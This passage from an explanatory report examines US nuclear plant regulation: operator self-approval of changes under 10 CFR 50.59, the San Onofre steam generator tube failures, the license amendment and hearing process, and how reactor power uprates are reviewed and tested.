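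There was also disagreement about what counted as a change. The staff argued that if an operator found broken or nonconforming equipment and passed up the first suitable opportunity to repair it, the operator had in effect changed the plant and had to evaluate the result. No policy governed whether an operator could delete material it considered unnecessary from its safety analysis report. Shortening the report could reduce the number of later changes the operator had to evaluate. The staff's interim position was that operators could remove material only when a change to the plant or its procedures made it out of date.

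The NRC published the staff's positions for comment in May 1997, and many commenters strongly opposed them. The agency concluded that it could not settle some of the issues through guidance and would have to change the rule. It proposed new wording in October 1998 and adopted a final version a year later.

### Zero increase or a minimal one?

The central choice was whether an operator should be able to accept any increase in risk without asking the NRC. One argument for a zero-increase test is that the NRC had approved a particular plant with particular calculated results, so it had not reviewed anything worse. A zero-increase test also leaves an operator less room to persuade itself that an increase is small, and it stops small increases from adding up.

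The cumulative effect of several changes can be serious, as the 10 percent dose allowance shows. Seven changes that each used the full allowance would remove just over half of the original gap between the calculated dose and the limit, unless the operator first reached a lower guideline for that type of accident. When the NRC proposed amending the Code of Federal Regulations, it acknowledged that too loose a threshold could erode safety margins, particularly as changes add up.

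But a test that allows no increase is hard to apply to probabilities. Engineers can rarely show that a new part is not even slightly more likely to fail than the old one, and under the staff's reading that uncertainty alone required an amendment. Thompson conceded that this reading applied regardless of how much a change mattered for risk. A strict test would also send many trivial applications to the NRC, leaving its reviewers less time for important ones. An operator might put off a worthwhile improvement because one minor effect would require months of review.

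The NRC chose to allow minimal increases, and it replaced the "margin of safety" test with the criteria on barrier limits and methods of analysis. Allowing minimal increases was probably the better choice, given how imprecise the original estimates were, but it left the problem of accumulation largely to the operators' judgment and the inspectors' sampling. Millstone is weak evidence for either side. Northeast did not evaluate the early offloads at all, so a stricter threshold would have made no difference.

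### New steam generators at San Onofre

The San Onofre case tested the rewritten rule on one of the largest replacements a plant can make. Each of the plant's two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, had two steam generators containing thousands of narrow tubes. Reactor water flows inside the tubes, which makes them part of the reactor coolant pressure boundary. A break in a tube is especially serious because radioactive material can escape with the surrounding steam, which leaves the containment on its way to the turbine.

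In 2004, Southern California Edison, the operator, chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the replacements. Edison found weaknesses in how Mitsubishi controlled its designs during early audits, and it kept the company under extra supervision until May 2006.

The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the report of a special inspection team, describes how the new generators differed from the old ones. Each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, made of an alloy that resists cracking better. Mitsubishi used a thicker plate to hold the ends of the tubes. It also removed a central support column to prevent a known problem in similar generators of the old design, where fast-flowing water near the column had worn the tubes. All the tubes now had a U-shaped bend at the top, where sets of V-shaped anti-vibration bars ran between them. The tubes held these bars in place, as the bars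 were not attached to the surrounding shell. According to the inspection team, such changes were common in replacement steam generators.

Edison evaluated the replacement under 50.59 and concluded that it needed amendments only for the technical specifications on tube inspection and repair and on peak containment pressure after an accident. It concluded that the rest of the design needed no prior approval. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation for Unit 2 in 2009 and raised no issues. Unit 2 returned to power in April 2010 and Unit 3 in February 2011.

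Some press and industry accounts later called the project a "like-for-like" replacement, which would mean the old and new generators were identical. According to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), Edison had not treated them as identical in its evaluation. Dapas, Dean and Tracy, all senior NRC managers, also considered the public's suspicion that Edison had shaped the design to avoid an amendment. They saw nothing wrong with an operator doing so, since the rule allows changes that meet the criteria. This is a fair reading of the rule, but it also means that the criteria influence what engineers build, and an operator may prefer a design that is easier to approve over one that is slightly better.

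### A small leak and a large amount of wear

At 3:05 p.m. on January 31, 2012, a radiation alarm alerted operators at San Onofre Unit 3 that reactor water was leaking through a steam generator tube. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half the permitted rate, but it was growing quickly. The operators reduced power and shut the reactor down at 5:31 p.m. Edison estimated the resulting dose to a member of the public at less than a ten-thousandth of a millirem, compared with an annual limit of 100 millirem.

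The condition of the tubes was much more worrying than the leak. After less than a year of operation, inspections found more than 160 tubes in each of Unit 3's steam generators that had rubbed against their neighbors. Over half of the worn places were deeper than 35 percent of the tube wall, the point at which the operator must plug a tube. Some tubes that had not yet leaked were worn 99 percent of the way through. Eight tubes failed pressure tests, and three of those would have leaked more than the permitted amount if a main steam pipe had broken.

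Unit 2, which had run longer, was already shut for refueling. Edison's first inspection there found no wear of this kind, but a later one with a more sensitive probe found two tubes worn about 14 percent of the way through, in the same region as the damage in Unit 3.

The cause was fluid-elastic instability. When fluid flows past a group of tubes fast enough, it adds energy to their vibration faster than the supports and the surrounding fluid can absorb it, and the vibration grows until the tubes hit something. Designers knew about this instability, but they concentrated on movement out of the plane of each U-shaped bend, which was more common. At San Onofre the tubes moved within that plane, sliding along the bars that were supposed to steady them.

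Two errors together allowed the vibration. Mitsubishi's computer model miscalculated the flow of steam and water around the tubes, so the real generators had much less margin than Mitsubishi had calculated. The bars also didn't press firmly enough on the tubes to prevent movement in the plane of the bend. Mitsubishi's early explanation for the greater damage at Unit 3 was that the unit's parts had been made more precisely. More uniform tubes and bars may have touched each other less firmly, which would have made the vibration worse.

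The NRC later cited Edison for failing to verify that the design was adequate. Both units had the same design error, but the NRC rated the violation as having low to moderate safety significance at Unit 3 and very low significance at Unit 2, where no tube had leaked.

### The plan to restart at 70 percent

In March 2012 the NRC sent Edison a confirmatory action letter, which recorded what Edison had agreed to do about the problem before restarting either unit. Edison replied that October with a plan for Unit 2 only. Edison would run the reactor at no more than 70 percent power for no more than 150 days, then stop and inspect the tubes again. Lower power would slow the steam and reduce vibration.

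A plant is normally free to run below its licensed power, so running San Onofre Unit 2 at 70 percent looked like a cautious step within the existing license. But the technical specifications required the steam generator tubes to remain sound over the full range of normal operation. In December 2012, NRC staff asked Edison how Unit 2 would meet that requirement up to full licensed power. Edison responded in April 2013 by applying for an amendment to limit the unit to 70 percent.

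Meanwhile, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had argued that the confirmatory action letter was in effect a license amendment, which would entitle the public to request a hearing. On May 13, 2013, an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel within the NRC that rules on such disputes, agreed. *FOE’s manipulative legal strategy for closing nuclear reactors*, an Atomic Insights blog post critical of the group, quotes the board's three reasons. The restart plan would let Edison operate without being able to meet all its technical specifications. It would also let Edison exceed the scope of its license. Finally, running the damaged generators would be a test or experiment that needed an amendment under the 50.59 criterion on methods of analysis.

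Edison announced on June 7, less than four weeks after the ruling, that it would close both units for good. But Edison's amendment application was also still undecided, and it had no restart plan for Unit 3. The NRC's commissioners then vacated the board's decision because the closure had made it moot, and they never decided whether the board was right.

NRC staff have since maintained that a confirmatory action letter isn't an amendment, because it only returns a plant to compliance with its existing license. The Nuclear Energy Institute warned that operators would be less willing to agree to such letters if the public could demand hearings on them. Neither argument fully rebuts the board's first point. If a plant can no longer do something its license assumes it can do, running it more gently does not restore compliance, and someone has to approve the new conditions.

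### Would an amendment review have found the fault?

After the closure, investigators for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) asked NRC officials whether Edison should have needed permission and whether a license amendment review could have identified the problem. A former deputy administrator of the NRC region that includes San Onofre said Edison should have needed permission, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The same official thought a review might have revealed the basic flaw in the design, Utility Dive reported.

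There is good evidence that Edison's evaluation was deficient. The Inspector General found that the project had changed at least 14 methods of analysis described in the safety analysis report and that Edison's screening did not mention them, so no one had considered whether any of them was a departure that required an amendment. Edison had also switched its stress-analysis program from ANSYS to ABAQUS and treated this as a change to part of a method. It was actually a change to a different method, so Edison should have asked whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for the purpose. The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspection had correctly determined whether an amendment was needed, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*.

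The NRC's staff took a milder view. They treated the ABAQUS error as a minor violation because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have needed approval. They noted that inspectors only sample an operator's work. They also maintained that Edison had been entitled to conclude that no amendment was necessary, and that the faults in its evaluation were "tangential" to the cause of the wear. But the staff were partly judging their own agency's performance, and the 14 unexamined methods make it hard to be as confident as they were about the amendment.

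Even if Edison had applied for a license amendment, the reviewers would have had to find the fault, and the evidence supports the staff's view that they probably would have missed it. No steam generator was known to have suffered this kind of instability. Designers in the United States, Japan and elsewhere assumed that preventing tubes from vibrating out of the plane of the bend would also prevent vibration within it. Dapas and colleagues reported that, even in 2015, the available design tools did not fully cover the problem. Reviewers in the 2000s would most likely have shared the designers' assumption.

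NRC reviewers might have had a better chance of finding the error in the flow calculation, but they would have needed a second calculation to do so. Mitsubishi's results showed a comfortable margin because the model that produced them was wrong. After the leak, Edison hired the engineering company AREVA to compare Mitsubishi's program, FIT-III, with another called ATHOS, and hired Westinghouse to carry out an entirely separate analysis. The NRC sometimes runs its own calculations when it reviews an application. But its guidance at the time was vague about how closely reviewers should examine vibration in steam generator tubes, so there is little reason to think they would have run their own for this one.

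The claim that an amendment review would have caught the fault is therefore unproven, and an ordinary review probably would not have caught it. A review that included an independent calculation of the flow could plausibly have done so. Edison could also have commissioned that calculation itself before installing the generators, without an amendment.

Another weakness, which received less attention, was that San Onofre's safety analysis report contained little detail about how the steam generators were designed or what standards their parts had to meet, because manufacturers generally treat such details as trade secrets. When the NRC's inspection team concluded in 2012 that Edison had properly reviewed the major design changes, it was comparing them with the report's description of the old generators. Fewer changes can conflict with a report that contains less detail. An operator could therefore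 depart a long way from proven practice without the comparison revealing it, as could also happen at Millstone, where the report had been wrong.

The NRC's staff concluded in 2015 that 50.59 remained adequate even for major replacements. They planned more training for inspectors and a correction to a misleading sentence that Edison's evaluation had quoted from the industry's guidelines. They also began work on a check that did not depend on the safety analysis report. A reviewer would first ask whether a new steam generator matched, or reasonably extended, a design with a good operating record. If it did not, specialists would examine it in detail and might check the manufacturer's calculation methods as well as the results. The staff wanted inspectors to be able to use the first step even when an operator did not need an amendment.

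## What must an operator show to have its license amended?

An operator seeking an amendment has to meet the same standard of reasonable assurance as a company seeking its first license. Under 10 CFR 50.92 (*Issuance of amendment*, eCFR), the considerations that govern initial licenses also guide decisions on amendments, as far as they apply. The NRC must separately decide whether the amendment may take effect before a public hearing on it has finished. This decision is about timing and is easy to mistake for a finding that the change is safe.

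### One application, from filing to decision

Commonwealth Edison, which held the Quad Cities licenses, applied on December 27, 2000, to raise the heat limit of both reactors by nearly 18 percent. Exelon took over the plant and the application early in 2001.

According to the eCFR, an application under 10 CFR 50.90 must fully describe the change and, where applicable, follow the form of an original license application. In practice, the operator submits new wording for the license or technical specifications, along with the analyses that justify it. If the change involves a "material alteration" of the plant, the NRC must issue a construction permit before it issues the amendment.

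NRC staff begin with an acceptance review to check whether the application contains enough information for a detailed review. They can ask the operator to fill gaps, or they can send the application back. This eliminates some weak applications before anyone has judged whether the change is safe.

Under 10 CFR 50.91, the NRC normally publishes a short description of the proposed amendment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allows 30 days for comments on whether the amendment involves significant hazards, not on whether to grant it. The operator must also send a copy of its application to the state. If the state doesn't respond, the NRC must try to telephone the responsible official before issuing the amendment. The state can't veto or delay the decision, because federal law gives the NRC sole responsibility for radiation safety at nuclear plants.

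Most of the detailed evidence comes later, in the operator's written answers to questions from staff. A notice in the Federal Register (2001) lists 31 letters that supplemented the Quad Cities application between February and November 2001, 18 of them in August and September. The staff then write a safety evaluation explaining whether the operator's analyses provide reasonable assurance. For a large uprate, that evaluation covers most of the plant's major systems.

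The staff also review an amendment's environmental effects, and can prepare a full environmental impact statement if they expect those effects to be significant. At Quad Cities they did not, so they wrote a shorter assessment that compared the uprate with the plant's original environmental statement from 1972. The plant would take no more water from the Mississippi River than before, but its condensers would warm that water by up to 28°F instead of 23°F. The staff expected more of the small organisms drawn through the plant to die, though not enough to matter for local populations.

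The warmer water also required a change to the plant's discharge permit. Exelon could not make full use of the uprate until environmental agencies in Illinois and Iowa approved it. An NRC amendment removes only the NRC's restriction, and other regulators may still limit what the plant does.

The NRC granted the uprate in late December 2001, almost exactly a year after the application and within days of the end of the comment period on the environmental assessment. It can also refuse an amendment or attach conditions to it.

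### Three tests for significant hazards

With each application, the operator must submit an analysis of whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration". The NRC may find that it does not if operating the plant under the amendment would not:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that the operator has already evaluated;
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident; or
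- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

These tests resemble the 50.59 criteria for self-approval, but the first and third allow larger changes. The NRC's *Attributes of a Proposed No Significant Hazards Consideration Determination* (2001), a guide for operators, advises that an increase is generally not significant if the result still meets the plant's licensing basis or the guidelines in the Standard Review Plan. For example, suppose a change would raise the calculated thyroid dose from a fuel-handling accident from 25 to 65 rem. The operator can't approve that change itself, but the NRC would generally not consider the increase significant, because 65 rem is below the guideline of 75 rem.

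The third test still uses the phrase "margin of safety", which the NRC removed from 50.59 in 1999. Under the guide's fairly narrow reading, a change that neither exceeds nor alters a design or safety limit does not significantly reduce the margin, even if it brings the plant much closer to that limit.

The second test covers the work of making a change as well as the finished result. An operator replacing a large component has to consider whether the installation itself could cause a new kind of accident.

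If the amendment passes all three tests, the NRC can put it into effect immediately and hold any requested hearing afterward. If it fails any of them, the NRC must complete a requested hearing first. The guide calls the tests "merely screening devices" for deciding when to hold a hearing. The staff do the same safety review whether or not the operator can support a finding of no significant hazards, so the finding is not an approval, and the staff may still approve a change without it.

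The guide calls for an analysis in plain English for the general public, usually with one or two paragraphs per test. It also advises operators to leave out specific values where possible, because the NRC might have to publish a new notice if a later letter changed one. This saves time, but members of the public may have to comment on whether an increase is significant without seeing its size in the notice. They would have to find the figures in the full application and interpret them.

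### How Three Mile Island changed the right to a hearing

In March 1979, part of the fuel melted in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The following year, the NRC let the operator vent radioactive krypton gas from the containment so that workers could enter and begin cleaning up. Steven Sholly and other opponents of the venting had asked for a hearing, but the agency went ahead without one.

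This matched how the NRC had long handled amendments. *Final Sholly Rule on Significant Hazards Considerations* (Olmstead, 1983), a draft by the agency's lawyers, traces the practice to a 1962 law that let the NRC's predecessor skip the usual 30-day notice when an amendment involved no significant hazards. The NRC would issue such an amendment and announce it afterward. Anyone affected could then request a hearing, but the amendment stayed in force in the meantime.

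In November 1980, a federal appeals court ruled in *Sholly v. NRC* that this was unlawful. The 1962 law had excused the NRC from giving notice, but if an interested person asked for a hearing, the agency had to hold it before the amendment took effect. The NRC warned that hearings on routine amendments could now disrupt plants for reasons unrelated to any important safety issue. In March 1981 it asked Congress to change the law.

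Congress agreed, and the new law took effect in January 1983. It let the NRC put an amendment into effect before a hearing if the agency found no significant hazards. It also required the agency to write down its standards for that finding, consult the state, and publish notices of proposed amendments at least every 30 days. The Supreme Court, which had agreed to hear the case, set aside the appeals court's ruling as moot. The NRC issued interim rules in April 1983 and final ones in March 1986.

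The public therefore lost the right to a prior hearing that it had won in *Sholly*, but it can now comment before most amendments take effect, which it could not do under the old practice.

### Is a hearing afterward worth having?

A hearing held after an amendment takes effect may come too late to matter. By then the operator may have bought equipment, installed it and run the plant with it for months, and a licensing board may be reluctant to order it all undone. In the Three Mile Island case, no later ruling could have reversed the release of krypton from the containment. NRC rules also bar opponents from petitioning for review of the finding that allows an amendment to take effect before a hearing.

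Who makes the finding is also a problem. When the NRC proposed its tests in 1980, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the tests mixed up the question of hazards with the final decision on the amendment, according to an NRC memo. The staff must judge early in their review how much a change would increase risk, then reach a supposedly independent conclusion about whether the increase is acceptable. They may find it awkward to decide that a hazard is significant after saying publicly that it isn't.

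Defenders of the system can reply that the staff must find reasonable assurance of safety before issuing any amendment, whether the hearing comes before or after. A board can still overturn or restrict an amendment after it is issued. Most amendments are also easy to reverse, so an operator that loses the hearing can return to the old test schedule or power level. Requiring the hearing first would let anyone with standing (a sufficient personal stake in the outcome) and one arguable issue delay an amendment, even one that would make the plant safer.

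The reply is convincing for reversible changes but much weaker for releases of radioactive material and for large, expensive modifications. 10 CFR 50.92 partly accounts for this difference by requiring the NRC to be "particularly sensitive" to amendments with irreversible consequences, such as one permitting a significant increase in the radiation a plant emits. But the provision doesn't guarantee a hearing beforehand, and it doesn't address money the operator has already spent.

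### When there is no time for comment

The NRC can shorten or skip public comment when an operator needs an amendment quickly, but only if the amendment involves no significant hazards.

| Situation | Public comment | Hearing, if someone requests one |
|---|---|---|
| Significant hazards | The notice offers a hearing | Before the amendment takes effect |
| No significant hazards | Normally 30 days beforehand | May come afterward |
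| No significant hazards, exigent | Two weeks beforehand, or a shorter local process | May come afterward |
| No significant hazards, emergency | Only afterward | May come afterward |

An "emergency" here means that, without a prompt amendment, a plant would have to shut down or reduce power, or could not restart or return to its licensed power. An operator can't use this route to obtain an uprate, because the rule covers increases only up to the power level the license already allows.

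Circumstances are exigent when the operator and the NRC must act quickly but have some time for public comment. The NRC can either publish a notice allowing at least two weeks for comment or announce the amendment through media near the plant and take comments by telephone. Fast amendments can also make a license stricter, as when the NRC reversed an uprate at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska.

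An operator could abuse these routes by applying late on purpose, so it must explain why the urgent situation arose and why it could not have avoided it. If the NRC concludes that the operator created the emergency by failing to apply in time, it will insist on the normal notice and comment period, even if the plant has to stay shut during that period. This penalizes poor planning directly, because the operator loses money each day the plant is shut.

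If an amendment involves significant hazards, the NRC must offer a hearing before approving it, even in an emergency. Only if the public is in imminent danger can the agency skip this step and issue an order directly.

### What approval rates can and can't show

If the other 90 or so operating US reactors receive amendments as often as Quad Cities Unit 2, the NRC issues roughly 500 a year. This is a crude estimate from a single reactor, and there are fewer separate reviews than amendments because one application often covers several reactors.

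Few of these amendments lead to a legal dispute. According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an article for investors (Gayed, 2026), the NRC expects hearing requests in about 15 proceedings a year, including those for new reactors and license renewals. It expects to grant the requests in about 60 percent of those proceedings and expects about a third to reach a hearing on the evidence. So the staff's review is the only outside check on the great majority of amendments.

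The length of a review is a poor guide to how thorough that check is, because an application may spend part of the time waiting in a queue or for the operator's answers. The purely administrative change to Exelon's rules on high-radiation areas took slightly longer to review than the Quad Cities uprate.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret, because an operator that expects a refusal can withdraw its application. Suppose operators submit 100 applications. The NRC approves 85 and refuses one, and the operators withdraw the other 14. The agency then approves 99 percent of the applications it decides but only 85 percent of those it receives. Neither figure includes applications that staff sent back at the acceptance review, or changes that operators abandoned after an early meeting with the agency.

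Some withdrawals have nothing to do with safety. Southern California Edison's request to run San Onofre Unit 2 at 70 percent power never received a decision because the company closed the plant. Other applications succeed only after the operator changes them substantially in response to staff questions. A high approval rate could therefore reflect either a demanding review, in which operators drop or repair weak proposals, or a lax one, in which nearly everything passes. To tell which, one would need to know how often staff questions changed an application, why operators withdrew applications, and how often approved changes later caused trouble.

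### New deadlines for hearings

The NRC is trying to make contested hearings much faster. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), published on March 3, it proposed strict deadlines in response to Executive Order 14300 and the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing. The agency announced the final rule on October 30, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule took effect on December 3 and applies to proceedings the NRC announces from that date.

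The rule creates three tracks, which Gayed describes:

| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without an approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most license renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Smaller power uprates | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The final version is less strict than the proposal, which would have given people only 30 days to request most hearings, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*. The NRC also dropped a plan to make opponents submit more of their evidence at the start. It did not change who may request a hearing or how strong an argument must be for a board to consider it.

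*NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, argues that hearings have sometimes dragged on over issues with little effect on safety or the environment. The old schedule allowed about nine months for the evidence stage alone, and that stage took substantially longer on average.

The new rule saves time mainly by starting hearings earlier. Boards used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review, but now the evidence stage normally begins as soon as a board accepts an issue for argument. This could disadvantage opponents, because much of the evidence about an application emerges during the staff's review.

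Suppose the NRC had given notice of the Quad Cities uprate two months after the application and put it on the Focused track. That track allows 110 days for a decision on the evidence, so to finish within 217 days of the notice, the evidence stage would have had to begin about 107 days after it, in mid-June 2001. By then Exelon and its predecessor had sent only 8 of the 31 letters that supplemented the application. Opponents can raise new issues when new information appears, and a board may postpone the evidence stage if the NRC staff can't yet take a position, but opponents would still have had to prepare their case while the application was changing.

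A faster hearing could nevertheless help opponents of an amendment that has already taken effect. The sooner a board rules, the less time the plant operates under a change that may be unjustified, and the less money the operator will have committed to it.

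## How is a reactor authorized to run at higher power?

An operator can't use 10 CFR 50.59 to raise a reactor's power limit, because the limit appears in both the license and the technical specifications. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, defines the limit as the maximum rate at which the reactor core may transfer heat to the coolant.

Because the limit applies to heat, an operator can sometimes produce more electricity without raising the limit. *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a study for Idaho National Laboratory, distinguishes uprates that add heat from "efficiency uprates", in which better equipment turns more of the same heat into electricity.

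Most uprates that add heat also involve changes to equipment, and the operator may be able to approve some of these itself. A larger transformer outside the reactor building might easily pass the 50.59 test. A larger feedwater pump is harder to justify because, if its controls failed, it might push more cold water into the reactor than the safety analysis report assumes. If it could, the operator would need the NRC's approval for the pump as well as for the extra power.

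The line between the two routes has confused operators. After a 2001 workshop on uprates that rely on better flowmeters, the NRC was asked whether its review begins when an operator installs the meter, relies on the meter's accuracy in its analyses, or raises power. The staff's answer only pointed to the general guidance on 50.59. Under that guidance, an operator may well be able to install the meter without NRC approval, but it can't use the meter's accuracy to run the reactor above the licensed limit.

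The NRC says more accurate instruments, better engineering models and new hardware make uprates possible. It recognizes three kinds of uprate, which rely on these improvements to different degrees.

### Better measurement

A measurement uncertainty recapture uprate raises power by less than 2 percent. It depends on knowing more accurately how much heat the reactor already produces.

Operators calculate a reactor's heat output mainly from the flow of feedwater and the energy each kilogram gains as it turns to steam. For example, if the flowmeter shows 1,600 kilograms per second and each kilogram gains 1.875 megajoules, the calculated output is 3,000 megawatts of heat (MWt). An error in the measured flow causes an almost equal percentage error in the calculated power, so if the flowmeter reads 1 percent low, the true output is about 3,030 MWt.

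To allow for such errors, NRC rules used to require the 102 percent assumption in analyses of a loss of coolant. In June 2000 the agency changed the rule to let operators assume a smaller error, according to the NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002). Many operators then installed more accurate meters. A common type sends pulses of ultrasound through the water and compares how long they take to travel with and against the flow.

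Suppose a plant has a license for 3,000 MWt and has analyzed its accidents at 102 percent of that:

power covered by the analysis = 3,000 × 1.02 = 3,060 MWt

If a new meter reduces the measurement error to 0.4 percent, the operator can apply for any limit that stays within 3,060 MWt after adding that error:

new limit = 3,060 ÷ 1.004 ≈ 3,048 MWt

The gain is 48 MWt, or 1.6 percent. The analysis still covers the plant, but the reactor produces more heat, and the gap between its licensed power and the analyzed power falls from 60 MWt to 12 MWt. If the meter is less accurate than the operator believes and the error is still 2 percent, the reactor could be running at 3,109 MWt, which is 49 MWt above the highest power analyzed. The safety case for the uprate therefore depends on the claimed accuracy of one measurement, and operators have since discovered errors in some of these meters.

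The old 2 percent margin also gave some protection against mistakes unrelated to flowmeters. But the rule's stated purpose was to allow for instrument error, and the accident analyses contain other pessimistic assumptions. Losing that protection matters more where an operator has already relaxed those assumptions to justify earlier changes.

The NRC staff do not examine an area in detail if an existing analysis already covers the proposed power. They concentrate on analyses that don't cover it, such as one that assumed exactly 3,000 MWt with no allowance for error. The operator therefore needs to sort the analyses correctly, much as it must screen changes correctly under 50.59.

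These are the cheapest and quickest uprates. Fidlow estimates that they cost about $1,400 per kilowatt of electrical capacity and take two to three years in total. Future ones may not need new meters. The NRC has been discussing with the industry a technique called data validation and reconciliation, in which software compares readings from many instruments around the plant to estimate power more accurately.

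### Unused room in the original design

A stretch power uprate raises a reactor's licensed power by up to about 7 percent, using capacity that the designers built into the plant but that went unused under its first license. The NRC's training manual explains this with terms from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The operating margin is the distance between normal operation and the operating limit, and the design margin is the distance between that limit and the higher one the designers analyzed. Suppose a reactor is licensed for 3,000 MWt, but its designers showed that the main systems could handle 3,200. A 5 percent stretch uprate would raise its licensed power to 3,150 MWt and reduce the design margin from 200 MWt to 50.

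In principle, a stretch uprate mostly requires the operator to change setpoints, the readings at which alarms sound or safety systems start. The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* says these uprates do not usually involve major modifications. Fidlow, however, finds that significant modifications are often necessary, and that they cost more than $3,000 per kilowatt and take five to seven years. Part of the reason may be that equipment with spare capacity in 1975 has since lost some of it to wear, or to changes that the operator approved under 50.59.

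An uprate's category depends on more than its size. The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists a 0.9 percent increase at Crystal River Unit 3 in Florida as a stretch uprate, although it is smaller than most measurement uprates. A 6.3 percent increase at Monticello, in Minnesota, was classed as an extended uprate in 1998, while a 7 percent increase at Millstone Unit 3 in 2008 was classed as a stretch uprate. How much a plant can raise its power before it needs major new equipment depends on how much spare capacity its designers built into the original equipment.

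The NRC's staff have no separate guidance for stretch uprates. According to the agency's *Regulations and Guidance for Power Uprates*, they rely on past approvals and on the review standard for extended uprates, because they expected few more stretch applications.

### New equipment

Extended power uprates exceed what the existing plant can handle, and the NRC has approved increases of up to 20 percent. The operator changes the fuel or its arrangement, partly to get more heat from the cooler parts of the core. The larger flow of steam and water usually requires a new high-pressure turbine, and often new pumps, heat exchangers, generator windings and transformers. Heavier parts may need stronger foundations.

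Before choosing a power level, the operator looks for pinch points, the items that would run out of margin first. The NRC's manual recommends checking that the design documents are correct and inspecting the plant itself, since a pump may no longer perform as documented. Sometimes the operator can restore the lost margin "solely through more sophisticated analysis." This is much cheaper than a new pump and may be justified if the old calculation was crude, but an analysis can also show margin that doesn't exist, as Mitsubishi's flow calculation for San Onofre did.

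Fidlow found that boiling water reactors were running at 114 percent of their original licensed power on average, compared with about 105 percent for pressurized water reactors. One reason for the difference is that the NRC accepted a General Electric report that sets out a common approach to increases of up to 20 percent for boiling water reactors. Pressurized water reactors have no equivalent, and a large uprate may require new steam generators, which are expensive.

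An operator can combine several uprates, and the total can exceed 20 percent. Peach Bottom Unit 2, a boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania, received increases of 5 percent in 1994, 1.62 percent in 2002, 12.4 percent in 2014 and 1.66 percent in 2017. Together they added 723 MWt, or about 22 percent of its original power. According to Fidlow, reactor suppliers now see potential for increases of about 30 percent at boiling water reactors and 20 percent at pressurized ones, although this would take changes in fuel, safety analysis and the suppliers' own limits. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, encourages operators to question whether supposed barriers to higher power are real.

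### What the reviewers re-examine

The first large extended uprates, including the one at Quad Cities, came two years before the NRC issued a dedicated standard for reviewing them. The NRC's *Review Standard for Extended Power Uprates* (2003), known as RS-001, directs staff to the acceptance criteria for each technical subject and supplies templates for the safety evaluation. The NRC divides the review into 13 areas, from materials to risk.

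Reviewers check that the hottest fuel stays within its limits in normal operation and in accidents. According to the NRC's manual, emergency cooling systems have nearly always had enough capacity for the extra heat without modification. The calculations behind these checks can still be wrong. The NRC (2012) reported that one uprate review ran late because of concern that fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, which forced a revision of the emergency cooling model.

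At higher power, a pipe break releases more energy into the containment, so reviewers reassess its peak pressure and temperature. The water that collects there gets hotter, which makes it harder for the emergency pumps to draw in. The reactor also holds more radioactive material, which raises the calculated doses from a leak.

Faster steam flow can shake equipment harder, wear away pipe walls more quickly, or change the vibration frequency so that a part that never moved before begins to resonate. These effects are hard to predict from the percentage increase in power, because a small change in flow can start a resonance.

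At higher power, the generator sends more current through the cables and transformers, which then need more cooling. Larger pump motors also draw more power. Reviewers also consider whether the grid would remain stable if it suddenly lost the plant's larger output, since the plant may need electricity from that grid to run its cooling pumps.

Running at higher power gives staff less time to respond after a shutdown. If the heat left after shutdown would boil away the water above the fuel in 60 minutes, 17.8 percent more heat would do it in about 51. An action that takes staff 45 minutes would then leave them about 6 minutes to spare instead of 15. The operator may have to revise procedures, retrain its staff and update the simulator they practice on.

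Dividing the work this way lets specialists handle each subject, but some failures involve several subjects at once. In a letter to the NRC about RS-001, Mario Bonaca, then chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote that corrosion, vibration, fatigue and cracking can interact to shorten a component's life. He thought the standard would help draw attention to these interactions but acknowledged that they are hard to identify explicitly.

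### Raising the power in steps

After an operator has the amendment and the new equipment, it raises power to the new limit gradually. The NRC's manual strongly recommends doing this in "controlled, conservative and well-monitored incremental steps." This process is called power ascension, and NRC staff review the plan for it as one of the 13 areas in RS-001.

Suppose a reactor has approval to raise its power from 3,000 to 3,450 MWt. The operator might stop at 3,150 and again at 3,300. At each level, called a test plateau, it holds power steady while staff measure vibration, pressures, temperatures, radiation and moisture in the steam. They compare the results with predictions and with limits they set beforehand. A reading slightly outside the prediction might require an explanation, while one above a firm limit would require them to reduce power.

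A plateau becomes a hold point if the operator may not raise power further until someone has reviewed the data. A group within the company can do the review, or the NRC can write a condition into the license that gives its own staff time to examine the results. NRC review protects better against wishful thinking, because the operator loses money each day it runs below the new limit.

Stepwise testing works well for effects that appear quickly and grow smoothly. If vibration rises from 20 percent of its limit to 30 and then 45, staff have reason to be cautious about the next step. Slow damage is harder to catch this way. A metal part vibrating 100 times a second goes through about 8.6 million cycles in a day. If it can survive only 100 million cycles, it will look sound after a one-day hold and break about 11 days later. The steam dryer failures at Quad Cities, which came months after the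 uprate, followed this pattern.

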